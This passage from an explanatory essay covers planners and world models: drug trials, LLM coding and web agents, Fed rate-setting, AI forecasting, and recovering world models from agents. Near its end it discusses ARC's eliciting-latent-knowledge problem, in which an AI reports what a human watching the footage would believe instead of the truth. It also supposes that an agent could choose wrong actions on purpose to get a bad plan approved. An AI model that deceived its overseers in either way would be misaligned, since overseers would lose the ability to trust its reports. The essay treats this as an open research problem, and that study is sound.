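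Trials are slow. Phase 3 alone takes one to four years. Trials can also give wrong results, and how much a positive result means depends on how well the company chose its candidates. Suppose a trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. If 5% of the drugs that enter such trials work, as in Scannell and colleagues' example with a correlation of 0.4, about 65% of the drugs that pass work. If the company had picked its molecules at random and only one in a thousand worked, about 3% of those that passed would work. Among drugs that also pass a second trial with new patients, the share that work rises to almost 99% in the first case but only 56% in the second.

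## Language-model agents in software and on websites

A programmer can often run a changed program and find out within seconds whether it works, while a drug company may wait years for a trial of its molecule. In software, a planner that proposes many changes and predicts little can therefore still do well. Language models now do much of this programming as agents. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one.

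The same models also work on websites and in company systems, where trying an action can have lasting effects. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that a single site such as Amazon has many actions that are hard or impossible to undo, including submitting an order and creating an account.

Suppose an agent gets a task right half the time. If the task is to repair a program and a reliable test exists, five independent attempts will include a working repair 97% of the time. An agent ordering a spare part from a live website may get only one attempt, so it has to predict which part will fit.

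### Proposing, rating and choosing

In most of these planners, a language model first proposes several candidates, which can be next actions or complete solutions. A predictor, serving as the world model, may describe what each candidate would lead to. Then a rater, often another language model, scores each candidate. The simplest way to choose is reranking, in which the planner writes several complete solutions and keeps the highest-scoring one. The alternative, tree search, also has to rate unfinished solutions.

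Tree search relies more on the rater than reranking does. Suppose a planner writes two complete solutions, each of which works half the time. If exactly one works, the rater picks it with probability $a$, so reranking succeeds with probability $1/4 + a/2$, or 65% for a rater that is right 80% of the time. Now suppose a tree search must choose between a good and a bad continuation at each of five steps and never backtracks. It succeeds with probability $a^5$, which is 33% for the same rater and 59% for one that is right 90% of the time.

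Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate the rater has to be for tree search to beat reranking. They had a language model write database queries, and short programs to solve school maths problems. Their artificial rater scored attempts against the right answers but reversed its score at a set rate. Tree search did worse than reranking when the rater was right 80% of the time or less, and did better only at about 90%. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long. Repeated correction, in which the model revises its best attempt, usually needed a perfect rater to beat reranking.

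Real raters weren't that good in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo correctly told a right database query from a wrong one about 76% of the time, and CodeLlama-13B, a smaller model, did so about 50 to 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues examined 50 of CodeLlama's mistakes and found that in half of them the model had preferred a query that didn't run. Showing CodeLlama the results of running the queries raised its accuracy from 49% to 80% on the harder set of questions.

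On the easier set, writing a single query answered 62.3% of the questions correctly. Using a specially trained rater to choose among five queries didn't help, and got 61.5%. When the same rater was given the results of running the queries, it got 70.3%, and a perfect rater would have got 71.0%. Running the queries therefore removed almost all of the scoring failures. Most of the remaining failures were search failures, in which none of the five queries was right.

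Tree search scored only 67.5% with the improved rater. More searching can also lose a correct answer. Repeated correction failed on 37 questions that reranking had answered correctly, and on 15 of them it had found a correct query but replaced it with a wrong one.

### Repeated attempts at fixing bugs

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes a test of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports from software projects. An agent has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. For each bug, the team's Code World Model wrote many candidate patches and 40 tests. A program discarded the tests that failed to reproduce the bug and kept five of the rest. It then selected the patches that passed the most existing project tests and, from those, submitted the one that did best on the five new tests.

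| Way of choosing the patch | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 53.9% |
| Most common patch, without running anything | 58.4% |
| Best of 16 patches, according to the tests | 65.8% |
| Perfect choice among 40 patches | 80.4% |

The gains from running the tests levelled off at about 16 patches, so most of the gap between 65.8% and 80.4% is probably scoring failure, where the model had written a working patch but its own tests didn't single it out. For about a fifth of the bugs, none of the 40 patches worked, and more attempts would probably have helped little.

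The team also ran a swap test on prediction. Code World Model learned partly from execution traces, which record what a program does line by line. If *x* is 3 and the program runs *y = x + 1*, the trace records that *y* is now 4. Adding traces to the training of a smaller version of the model raised its accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of bugs it fixed barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding recordings of agents working on code then raised that share to 22.1%.

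A plausible explanation is that an agent that can run the code has little need to predict the result. It is limited by its ability to write a working patch and by how well the available tests distinguish working patches from broken ones.

### Predicting what a program will do

When a judge lacks the machine or data needed to run a program, a language model may be able to predict the result. For functions of up to 13 lines, the full Code World Model predicted the output correctly 88% of the time when it wrote out the trace and 94% of the time when it reasoned in ordinary language.

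Language models predict what a program will do less accurately when the program or its run is longer. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the results of 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests, without running any code. One program runs its main loop five times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but its accuracy fell from 93% on short inputs to 77% on long ones. It gave the correct values of variables partway through a long run 65.5% of the time. On one routine from a real software library, it got 6 of 120 answers right, and no other model got any. The longer inputs also changed which parts of the program ran, so length may not explain the whole drop.

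Finding mistakes by reading also gets harder as programs get longer. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports how often a model detects that a program violates a stated rule, before and after training on traces of bugs.

| Task | Short case | Long case |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a program's output (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 93% (short input) | 77% (long input) |
| Apply text operations one after another (Code World Model) | 75% (two operations) | 25% (five operations) |
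| Notice a broken rule, before training on traces | 81% (up to 25 lines) | 30% (101 to 200 lines) |
| Notice a broken rule, after training on traces | 92% (up to 25 lines) | 57% (101 to 200 lines) |

In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) reports that Code World Model got single text operations right about 95% of the time but got five in a row right only 25% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, the second figure would be 79%. Rahmani attributes the gap to the way language models split text into chunks. A small change can cause nearby letters to be split differently, so each operation makes the next one harder. The model made no mistakes in five operations on numbers, lists and other kinds of data, though Rahmani tried only ten examples of each kind.

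Rahmani also had the model follow a program that repeatedly shuffles the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, mostly because it miscopied the program's next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step, the model still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 shuffles, which works out to about one mistake in 1,200 steps. A judge who has a complete list of commands can do the same by feeding them to the model one at a time.

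The decline may also be less of a problem for newer models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that models' predictions generally get worse when a program goes through more decision points as it runs, but Gemini 3 Pro's don't.

Models can also predict whether a program will ever stop, which running it can't always settle, because a program still running after an hour may stop in the next minute or never. This is the halting problem that Wentworth raised. The Meta team tested such predictions on 230 programs, half of which eventually stop. Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size, were each right about 94% of the time. This supports Christiano's reply that a judge can send back the unclear cases.

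### Simulating web pages before clicking

A web agent can look ahead in a similar way. In WebDreamer, by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o proposes several actions and describes how the page would change after each one. It then rates each imagined result as complete, on track or incorrect. As in MPC, the agent carries out the best-rated action and then replans.

WebDreamer completed 23.6% of 233 tasks in copies of three websites, while an agent that acted without looking ahead completed 17.6%. On 100 tasks on live websites, WebDreamer completed 37% and the other agent completed 26%. WebDreamer did best when it looked one step ahead.

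The copies also allowed a real tree search, in which the agent clicks, sees what happens, resets the site and tries another path. This succeeded 26.2% of the time, slightly more often than WebDreamer, but on shopping tasks it took 786 seconds on average, compared with 179 for WebDreamer. Gu and colleagues couldn't try tree search on live shops because they couldn't reset them.

Unlike the simple agent, WebDreamer both compared several actions and predicted their results. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests these separately, also with a GPT-4o agent on copies of websites. The agent completed 13.9% of tasks when it proposed a single action at each step, 21.8% when it proposed five and chose among them, and 28.5% when it also saw predictions of what each action would do. Comparing actions therefore added slightly more than prediction did.

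Web pages are long, and a click often changes only a small part of them, so a prediction can be nearly right and still leave out the part that matters. The researchers therefore trained the model that made the predictions in this experiment by rewarding it when another language model could use its prediction to tell the page that really followed an action from a page that followed a different action. On new examples, the other model chose correctly 81% of the time with these predictions, compared with 75% with those from WebDreamer's own trained predictor and 49%, no better than guessing, with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also made the predictions behind the WebDreamer results above, so much of WebDreamer's gain may have come from comparing actions.

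### Predictions add little to a good rater

In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictions still help phone-app agents when the rater is good. They changed only the rater, keeping the proposed actions and predicted screens the same. When Claude Opus 4.8 rated the actions using the predictions, its picks matched the recorded correct action 2.5 percentage points more often than the agent's own first choices did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the small model that had proposed the actions, did 1.4 points worse when it rated them with the same predictions.

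They then trained two raters on the same examples of correct actions and showed predicted screens to only one of them. Training raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.96, and the two raters differed by less than 0.001. On 116 phone tasks, the trained rater without predictions raised the strongest agent's success rate from 40.8% to 46.6%, while an untrained rater with predictions raised it to 42.2%. Results were mixed on a set of small web tasks, where the untrained rater with predictions did better with one of the two agents.

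The gain in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* is consistent with this. In a separate test of choosing between two actions, predictions raised a simply trained rater's accuracy from 82% to 89%. WebArbiter, a rater trained to reason before it decides, also reached 89% without predictions, so prediction seems to make up for a weak rater.

Even perfect predictions may not help much. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use ordinary desktop programs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state can be saved and restored. At every step, the researchers carried out each of the three proposed actions, took real screenshots of the results, reset the machine and showed the screenshots to the rater. They also tried giving the agent a tutorial for the task, usually one written by another language model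 after a web search. The table gives success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B, which both proposed and rated the actions.

| Tasks | Rater sees only the actions | Rater also sees real screenshots, two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday programs, no tutorial | 47.4% | 50.6% |
| Everyday programs, with tutorial | 57.4% | 57.7% |
| Scientific programs, with tutorial | 40.2% | 40.4% |

The tutorial more than doubled the success rate on the scientific programs, which was 18.3% without it. A perfect view of the next two steps added almost nothing, and looking three steps ahead made little difference either.

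Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,116 failures by cause. Most often, the agent wrongly concluded that the task was finished. The second most common cause was that the rater couldn't tell from the screenshots what remained to be done, so it often chose an action that had already failed. These are mostly scoring failures that occurred despite a perfect world model, as when KataGo misjudged rings of stones. However, the raters had no special training, and better ones might make more use of the screenshots.

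Agents can also misuse a simulator when the decision to consult it is left to them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents seldom consulted one even when it would have helped, and that larger models did so less often than smaller ones.

The quality of the proposed actions also limits these agents. In Tang and colleagues' recorded phone steps, the agent's first choice matched the correct action 43.8% of the time, and using the trained rater increased this to 50.1%. A perfect rater would have reached only 56.1%, because at the other steps none of the proposed actions matched. Some of the unmatched actions may have worked anyway, but better proposals would probably help phone agents more than better predictions of the next screen.

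These experiments measure whether an agent finishes a task, and most of them run on machines that the researchers can reset. They therefore don't show that prediction is easy where it matters most, which is before an irreversible action. The harmful effects of such an action often don't appear on the next screen. For example, a shop's confirmation page looks the same whether or not the part fits the buyer's machine.

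Simulated environments are more clearly useful for training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and websites. Training agents partly in this simulator gave better results than training them only in real environments. Agents can also use the simulator to practice tasks that would do permanent damage if practiced in a real environment.

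### What the person who approves the plan can run

Suppose an agent proposes a program to merge duplicate records in a company's customer database and email the affected customers. The manager who must approve it can't program, but a colleague can restore last night's backup on a separate computer and run the program there. The manager can then see how many records it merged, look at fifty of them, and check that the total owed by customers hasn't changed, without anyone having to predict what the program does to the records.

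The test copy is itself a world model, and it can be wrong wherever it differs from the original. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the rehearsed and real screens differed in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly in colours and advertisements, but the researchers had started each rehearsal moments earlier from an exact copy. A copy made from last night's backup lacks this morning's orders. The colleague has also switched off the email, so the test can't show how customers will react.

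Passing a test is also weak evidence if the test is poor. Code World Model's own tests failed to pick out many of the patches that worked. If the same agent writes a program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both, and then the program passes. The manager's total of what customers owe is a better check because it doesn't depend on how the agent understood the job. A program that passes every test can still fail on an input that nobody tried.

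Running a program also shows only what that program does, which may not be what the user wanted. *DuET*, a 2026 paper on predicting test results, has a language model work out what a correct program should print. The model can write the program and run it, or write the method in plain steps and follow them itself. For runs of up to about 100 steps, the second method often gave better answers, because a computer executes any mistakes in the code as written.

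Users usually have no test copy of somebody else's website. But they can let the agent do the steps that are easy to undo, such as searching, comparing and filling the basket, and have it stop before the final click. The real basket then shows the item, the price and the delivery address. If only the last step is irreversible, the user needs a prediction only for that step.

For that step, the person needs to know things that testing the website can't reveal, such as whether the part fits and whether the seller is honest. They may know less than the agent does, but they can still ask for a plan that depends less on these facts, such as buying from a shop that accepts returns. For the customer database, they can email twenty customers first and wait a day for replies.

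## Setting interest rates

A central bank can't try out an interest rate on twenty households first, the way a company can email twenty customers before it emails the rest, because the rate applies to the whole economy. Most of the rate's effect also takes a year or more to arrive.

Setting interest rates involves very little search. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, mostly sets one number, the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. Its rate-setting committee has eight regular meetings a year and usually moves the rate up or down by a quarter or half a percentage point, or leaves it alone. Five options at eight meetings make 390,625 possible paths for a year, few enough for a computer to try them all. Predicting what each path would do to jobs and prices is the hard part.

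### How the Fed's staff compute a path

The Fed's economists use a large model of the US economy called FRB/US. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, explained in *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy* (2012) how they use it to compute an "optimal control" path for the interest rate. First they adjust the model until it reproduces a baseline forecast, such as one based on the committee members' projections. Then they search for the path that minimizes a loss function, a step Yellen covers in one sentence of a footnote.

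Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*, give the cost as

$$L = \sum_{t=0}^{T} 0.99^t\left[(\pi_t-2)^2 + (u_t-u^*)^2 + (\Delta i_t)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is inflation in quarter $t$, $u_t$ is unemployment, $u^*$ is its normal long-run level, and $\Delta i_t$ is the change in the interest rate. The sum runs over 20 years. The cost is quadratic, like the heater's.

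The Federal Reserve's *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model, Accessible Data* (2014) puts unemployment at 8.22% and inflation at 1.55% in the third quarter of 2012. If normal unemployment is 6%, the unemployment term in the loss function is 4.9 and the inflation term only 0.2. So the path with the lowest loss brought unemployment down quickly, even though inflation would later be slightly too high.

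In Yellen's April 2012 exercise, the optimal path kept the rate near zero until late 2015, about a year longer than the baseline. She compared it with two formulas by the economist John Taylor. The first, from 1993, is

$$R = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi-2) + 0.5Y$$

where $R$ is the recommended rate and $Y$ is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy produces more or less than it can sustain. The second formula, from 1999, doubles the weight on $Y$. Yellen estimated $Y$ as 2.3 times the gap between 5.6% and actual unemployment, which makes it about −6 for the third quarter of 2012. The first formula then gives a rate of 0.3% and the second −2.7%. The rate couldn't go that far below zero, and Yellen thought this was a reason to keep it low for longer afterwards.

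Yellen repeated the exercise in November. IOL's *Ins and outs of Yellen's policy path* reports that the model predicted unemployment of 6.5% by mid-2015 on the optimal path, 7% on the Fed's baseline and 7.5% under a traditional rule. The Fed kept its rate near zero until December 2015, close to the optimal path, and unemployment in June 2015 was 5.3%. Even the closest prediction was 1.2 points too high, which is more than the 1-point gap the model predicted between the best and worst plans. The ranking of the plans may still have been right, since an error that shifts all three predictions equally doesn't change their order.

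The computed path also changes a lot with the weight on unemployment, the economic outlook and the model. Brayton and his co-authors found that making unemployment count ten times as much delayed the first rate rise by three quarters. With the outlook and model of late 2012, the optimal path started rising three quarters later than the baseline, but with those of late 2014 it started rising earlier. Yellen said it would be imprudent to put too much weight on such calculations.

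To predict what an interest-rate plan will do, the staff also have to predict whether the public will believe it, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a heater. The late-2012 path works partly because people expect low rates for years and start spending sooner. In 2016 the plan requires the committee to accept inflation above its target, but by then the committee has already had the benefit and would rather raise rates. If people foresee this, they won't start spending sooner, and the plan loses that benefit.

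### People respond to the plan

*The future of Federal Reserve policy* (2012), a blog post about Yellen's exercise, calls it shocking that she took FRB/US seriously. Its author guesses that the model resembles those of 1970, which economists had "debunked as policy tools by the mid-1970s". Robert Lucas published the best-known criticism of those models in 1976. The Lucas critique, as it is now called, is that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so patterns in past data may disappear once a planner relies on them.

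Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation matches expectations, and half a point lower for every point of unexpected inflation. For years inflation has wandered around 2%, and everybody has expected 2%. So in the records, 3% inflation goes with 5.5% unemployment, and 1% with 6.5%. A planner fits a line to these records. Its targets are 2% inflation and 4% unemployment, and it adds up the squared misses, as the Fed's staff do.

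| | Inflation | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 2% | 6% | 4.0 |
| Best plan, as predicted | 2.8% | 5.6% | 3.2 |
| Same plan, once people expect 2.8% | 2.8% | 6% | 4.6 |
| After many rounds of replanning | 3% | 6% | 5.0 |

The search found the true minimum of the planner's cost function, and the line fitted the past perfectly. Replanning solved the problem for the owner of the cold house, but it makes things worse here. Each time people come to expect the current inflation, the planner raises it a little more to surprise them again, until the added inflation would do more harm than another surprise would do good.

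A judge could have rejected this plan without seeing the data, just by knowing that people eventually notice inflation. Something similar happened in the United States, partly because of rising oil prices. In 1969 unemployment was 3.5% and inflation about 5%, and by 1975 both were above 8%.

FRB/US differs somewhat from the model the blog post describes. According to a Federal Reserve (2017) description, the federal funds rate has no direct effect in FRB/US and works only through what people expect future rates to be. But the optimal-control exercises also make the strong assumption that everyone understands and believes the plan.

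### Trying a plan in rival models

Economists can't put the real economy inside a planner, as researchers did with simulators for robot arms, but they can tune a plan in one model and then run it in another that stands in for the real economy. *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003) does this with five models of the US economy.

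Their plans are rules that set the interest rate from its previous level and from current or forecast values of inflation and the output gap. The loss is the variance of inflation plus a weight times the variance of the output gap, with a limit on how much the rate may fluctuate. They found the best rule for each model, then ran it in the other four. For each rule, the table shows the model where it did worst, measured by how much its loss exceeded that of the best rule of a similar kind for that model.

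| Rule tuned to | Output weight one third | Output weight one |
|---|---|---|
| Small textbook model | 174% | 262% |
| Fuhrer–Moore model, with slow-moving inflation | 831% | no unique outcome |
| Fed staff's model | 85% | 106% |
| Orphanides–Wieland model | 81% | 102% |
| Taylor's model of several countries | 22% | no unique outcome |
| Average of all five | 19% | 23% |
| One fixed benchmark rule | 16% | 20% |

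"No unique outcome" means that in at least one model, the economy could follow many paths under the rule, depending on what people happened to expect.

In *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, Levin and Williams (2003) use a similar loss function and calculate that the 1970s were about 125% worse than the 1990s. A rule that is ideal in one plausible model can therefore do damage in another that exceeds the difference between one of the worst decades since the war and one of the best.

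The benchmark rule in the last row is

$$i_t = i_{t-1} + 0.4\,(\pi_{t+4}-\pi^*) + 0.4\,y_t$$

Each quarter the bank starts from the last rate. It adds 0.4 points for every point by which it expects inflation to exceed the target $\pi^*$ a year from now, and 0.4 for every percentage point of output gap $y_t$. If the bank expects inflation to be one point above target and output is one percent below potential, the rate stays the same. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but not the inflation forecast or the output gap used in it.

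Simple rules work better across models, but simplicity alone isn't enough. The rules in the first five rows have the same form as the benchmark, and they failed because their numbers were tuned to one model. Levin and Williams found that fully optimal policies and three-number rules were about equally fragile when they came from a single model. But a complicated rule has more numbers to tune, and in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999) found that complicated rules typically did poorly outside the model they came from, while simple rules that adjust the previous rate in small steps did well in all four models tested.

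The people in all these models have rational expectations, which makes the models more alike than they look. Levin and Williams added a model in which people only look backwards. Every optimal policy from their forward-looking textbook model made the backward-looking economy unstable. Rules tuned to the average of their three models still did well when the central bank cared about both output and inflation, with an average loss at most 24% above the lowest possible. When the bank cared only about inflation, no rule worked well in all three models.

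Levin and Williams also mention the economist Patrick Minford's reading of this work, in which each member of a committee has a different model in mind and a robust rule is one they can all accept, though it is nobody's favourite. On this reading, the committee can approve a plan without agreeing on whose predictions are right. But the rule protects them only against the kinds of economy that at least one member has thought of.

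### Do the planners forecast better than outsiders?

If a judge must predict as well as the planner, it helps to know how much better the planner's predictions are than other people's. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared inflation forecasts by the Fed's staff with those of commercial forecasters from 1970 to 1991. The staff's forecasts were so much better that somebody who had both should have put almost no weight on the commercial one. The commercial forecasters apparently knew little that the staff didn't, unlike in the earlier example of two forecasters with independent errors, where even the weaker forecast was useful.

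The Fed's forecasting lead didn't last. D’Agostino and Whelan, in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, found that between 1992 and 2001 the Fed was ahead only on inflation, and only over a very short horizon. Chudik and Martínez García (2026), in *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, reached a similar conclusion for the years before the pandemic, except that the Fed kept its edge when inflation came in unexpectedly low.

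Romer and Romer also noticed that commercial forecasters changed their forecasts after the Fed moved its rate, as if the move had revealed something the Fed knew. *The Fed’s Response to Economic News Explains the “Fed Information Effect”* (Bauer and Swanson, 2019) offers the simpler explanation that the Fed and the forecasters were both reacting to the same public news.

A judge who forecasts as well as the planner may still forecast badly. In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank then asked former Fed chair Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. In his 2024 report, he found that other central banks and private forecasters had made similar mistakes, and that unusually large errors were probably unavoidable in those years. Energy prices had jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, which hardly any forecaster had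 foreseen.

Bernanke found many problems, including badly outdated software and serious shortcomings in the Bank's main model. He also recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios beside its central forecast, showing how the economy might develop if an important assumption turned out wrong. Outsiders who can't forecast any better than the Bank could then still judge whether its response to each scenario would be sensible.

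### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as professionals. In the latest round of a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Chance alone would usually produce a larger gap. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine in the previous round.

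The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this and says AI systems haven't matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection that contest questions are short-term is fair.

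*FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the questions in the round before last were about events due between January and May 2026. A typical one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A central bank needs to forecast inflation over the next one to three years, but nobody has yet been able to score today's AI systems on forecasts that far ahead.

They also ask what will happen, whereas a judge needs to know what would happen if somebody carried out the plan. The answers can be opposite. Suppose a central bank raises rates whenever it sees inflation coming, and each rate rise removes only half of that inflation. In the records, high inflation then tends to follow rate rises, so a forecaster who predicts more inflation after hearing of a rate rise will usually be right and score well. A judge who used that forecaster to evaluate a proposed rate rise would conclude that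 it causes inflation and reject it.

Someone has also chosen the question for the contestants, so they don't have to work out that car deliveries are the thing to worry about. Wentworth thought a judge without expertise would miss this.

### Would a better planner do much better?

If part of the future can't be predicted by anyone, that limits how much a better planner could gain. Suppose inflation would vary around its target with a variance of 4, a typical miss of two points, and the bank can cancel whatever part of the miss it predicts. A forecast that has a correlation of 0.5 with the miss explains a quarter of the variance, which leaves a variance of 3 and a typical miss of 1.7 points. With a correlation of 0.7, the typical miss is 1.4 points. If no forecaster could ever exceed 0.7, no planner could reduce the typical miss below 1.4 points, however long it searched.

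Nobody knows where the limit of prediction is. *The copier line*, a forum post about ForecastBench, counts 527 forecasters, human and AI, on questions where they could see a market price. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. That would happen if the price already contained nearly everything predictable, or if the forecasters all relied on the same news and none had a better understanding of the world. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a planner with a better understanding would forecast.

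Even with perfect hindsight, the Fed might not have been able to reduce inflation much in 2021. Reifschneider (2024), in *US monetary policy and the recent surge in inflation*, simulated a Fed that began raising rates that year, much faster than it really did. Inflation in 2021 and 2022 hardly changed, though it probably would have returned to 2% sooner afterwards, with higher unemployment and lower real wages. Fortune's *Don't blame the Fed* (2023) describes a similar simulation by the economist David Wilcox, in which an earlier start lowers peak inflation from 8.6% to about 7.6%. To prevent the surge altogether, the Fed would have had to cause a very sharp recession.

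In these simulations, the interest rate itself limits what a planner can achieve, because it works slowly and hurts employment. Both men used to work at the Fed, and their results depend on models of the kind that had trouble with this inflation. Reifschneider did get much the same answer using several accounts of how inflation behaves. But a better planner might have seen the weak point in the energy supply and recommended more gas storage, which a search over interest rates alone cannot find.

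Forecasts that do little better than naive methods can be a sign of good planning. D'Agostino and Whelan found that after 1991 both the Fed and commercial forecasters lost much of their advantage over naive methods, possibly because the Fed had become better at keeping inflation steady. Similarly, if a heating controller keeps a house close to 20 °C, a visitor who always guesses 20 will forecast about as well as the controller's model, but won't know how cold the house would get with the heater off. A judge who matches the planner's forecasts in calm years may therefore be much worse at predicting the effects of a new kind of plan.

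Some unusual plans are easy to judge roughly. Under Paul Volcker, the Fed let its rate rise above 19% in 1981 to end the inflation of the 1970s. Inflation fell from over 13% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983, and unemployment reached 10.8%. It was easy to predict a recession and lower inflation, but much harder to predict how deep the recession would be or judge whether it would be worth it. Economists still argue about whether it was.

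## Giving the judge access to a better world model

Critics of the Fed couldn't use a much better model of the economy, because nobody had one. But if an AI plans well because it predicts well, someone judging its plan might be able to use its predictions without having to predict as well as the AI does.

### Recovering a model from the planner's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probabilities of each action's outcomes in a given state never change.

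The agent receives a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For some failure rate $\delta$ below 1, the agent's chance of reaching each goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a button turns on a green light 70% of the time, but the judge doesn't know this number. The judge asks the agent to pull one of two levers and then press the button ten times. With the left lever, the agent succeeds if the light comes on at most $r$ times, and with the right lever, if it comes on more than $r$ times.

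When $r$ is 6, a good agent pulls the right lever, because seven or more lights come up 65% of the time. When $r$ is 7, it pulls the left lever, because seven or fewer come up 62% of the time. Since the agent changes levers between 6 and 7, the judge can work out that the button's probability is between 65% and 74%. With 100 presses, the range narrows to 69.4% to 70.4%. The judge only has to see which lever the agent would pull for each $r$, without anyone pressing the button. Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state gives the judge a complete world model.

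An imperfect agent may switch levers too early or too late. If the true probability is $P$, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

So even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception, because they need to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the probabilities from these agents' choices.

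They also tried the method on an agent in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model still had a low average error. The error shrank as the agent learned to reach longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of their world, though randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

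MuZero's model was poor at evaluating strategies that MuZero itself wouldn't choose. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because MuZero learned to pursue only one goal in each game.

A judge may learn little about rare catastrophes from the recovered model, because the model's error can be larger than the probability of a rare event. For example, if an agent handles 101 subgoals with a failure rate of 10%, the error for an event with a probability of 70% is at most 6.8 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the error can be 0.47 points, almost five times the probability itself.

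The judge also needs a list of states, which nobody could write for a national economy. Even the 20-state world has 2,000 probabilities to recover. The method also assumes that the agent tries to reach every goal the judge sets. An agent that wanted the judge to approve a bad plan could deliberately choose the wrong actions.

### Asking the planner what it predicts

It would be simpler to ask the planner in words. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described why this is hard, and named the problem eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. The AI has learned to predict what the camera will show after each plan. A thief could steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict the footage well, the AI probably has to represent internally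 whether the diamond is still there. The problem is to train it to report this when asked.

People can train the AI on cases where they are sure of the answer, but two ways of answering fit those cases equally well. The AI can report what it predicts about the diamond, or it can work out what a person watching the footage would believe and report that. The answers differ only when the footage would fool people, which is when the judge most needs help.

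More training examples can make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 examples and the footage fools them in 100. An AI that reports the truth agrees with 99% of the labels, while one that reports what people would believe agrees with all of them, so training favours the second. Opening the vault would correct some labels, but the judge of a plan for the whole economy has no comparable way to check directly.

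In 2022 ARC paid $274,000 in prizes for ideas, but none of them solved the problem in the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by one of ARC's researchers, describes work on the more basic question of how to estimate a neural network's behaviour by analysing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, instead of running it on examples. People could then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action that never shows up in tests, and train the network to make that action less likely.

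So far, ARC has a method that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the team says in its post that it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to handle it. Detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons is closer to the diamond problem, but that work is "mostly on the back burner", and the post's author can't explain how it would work. Eliciting latent knowledge therefore remains unsolved.

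Richens and colleagues think their result points to a way around such problems, because the judge observes the AI's choices and doesn't have to trust its answers. But the AI also has to learn what "the diamond is in the vault" means as a goal. If it learned the goal from camera footage, it may be pursuing "the camera shows a diamond", and its bets would then reveal accurate predictions about the camera rather than the diamond.

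### A predictor that doesn't act

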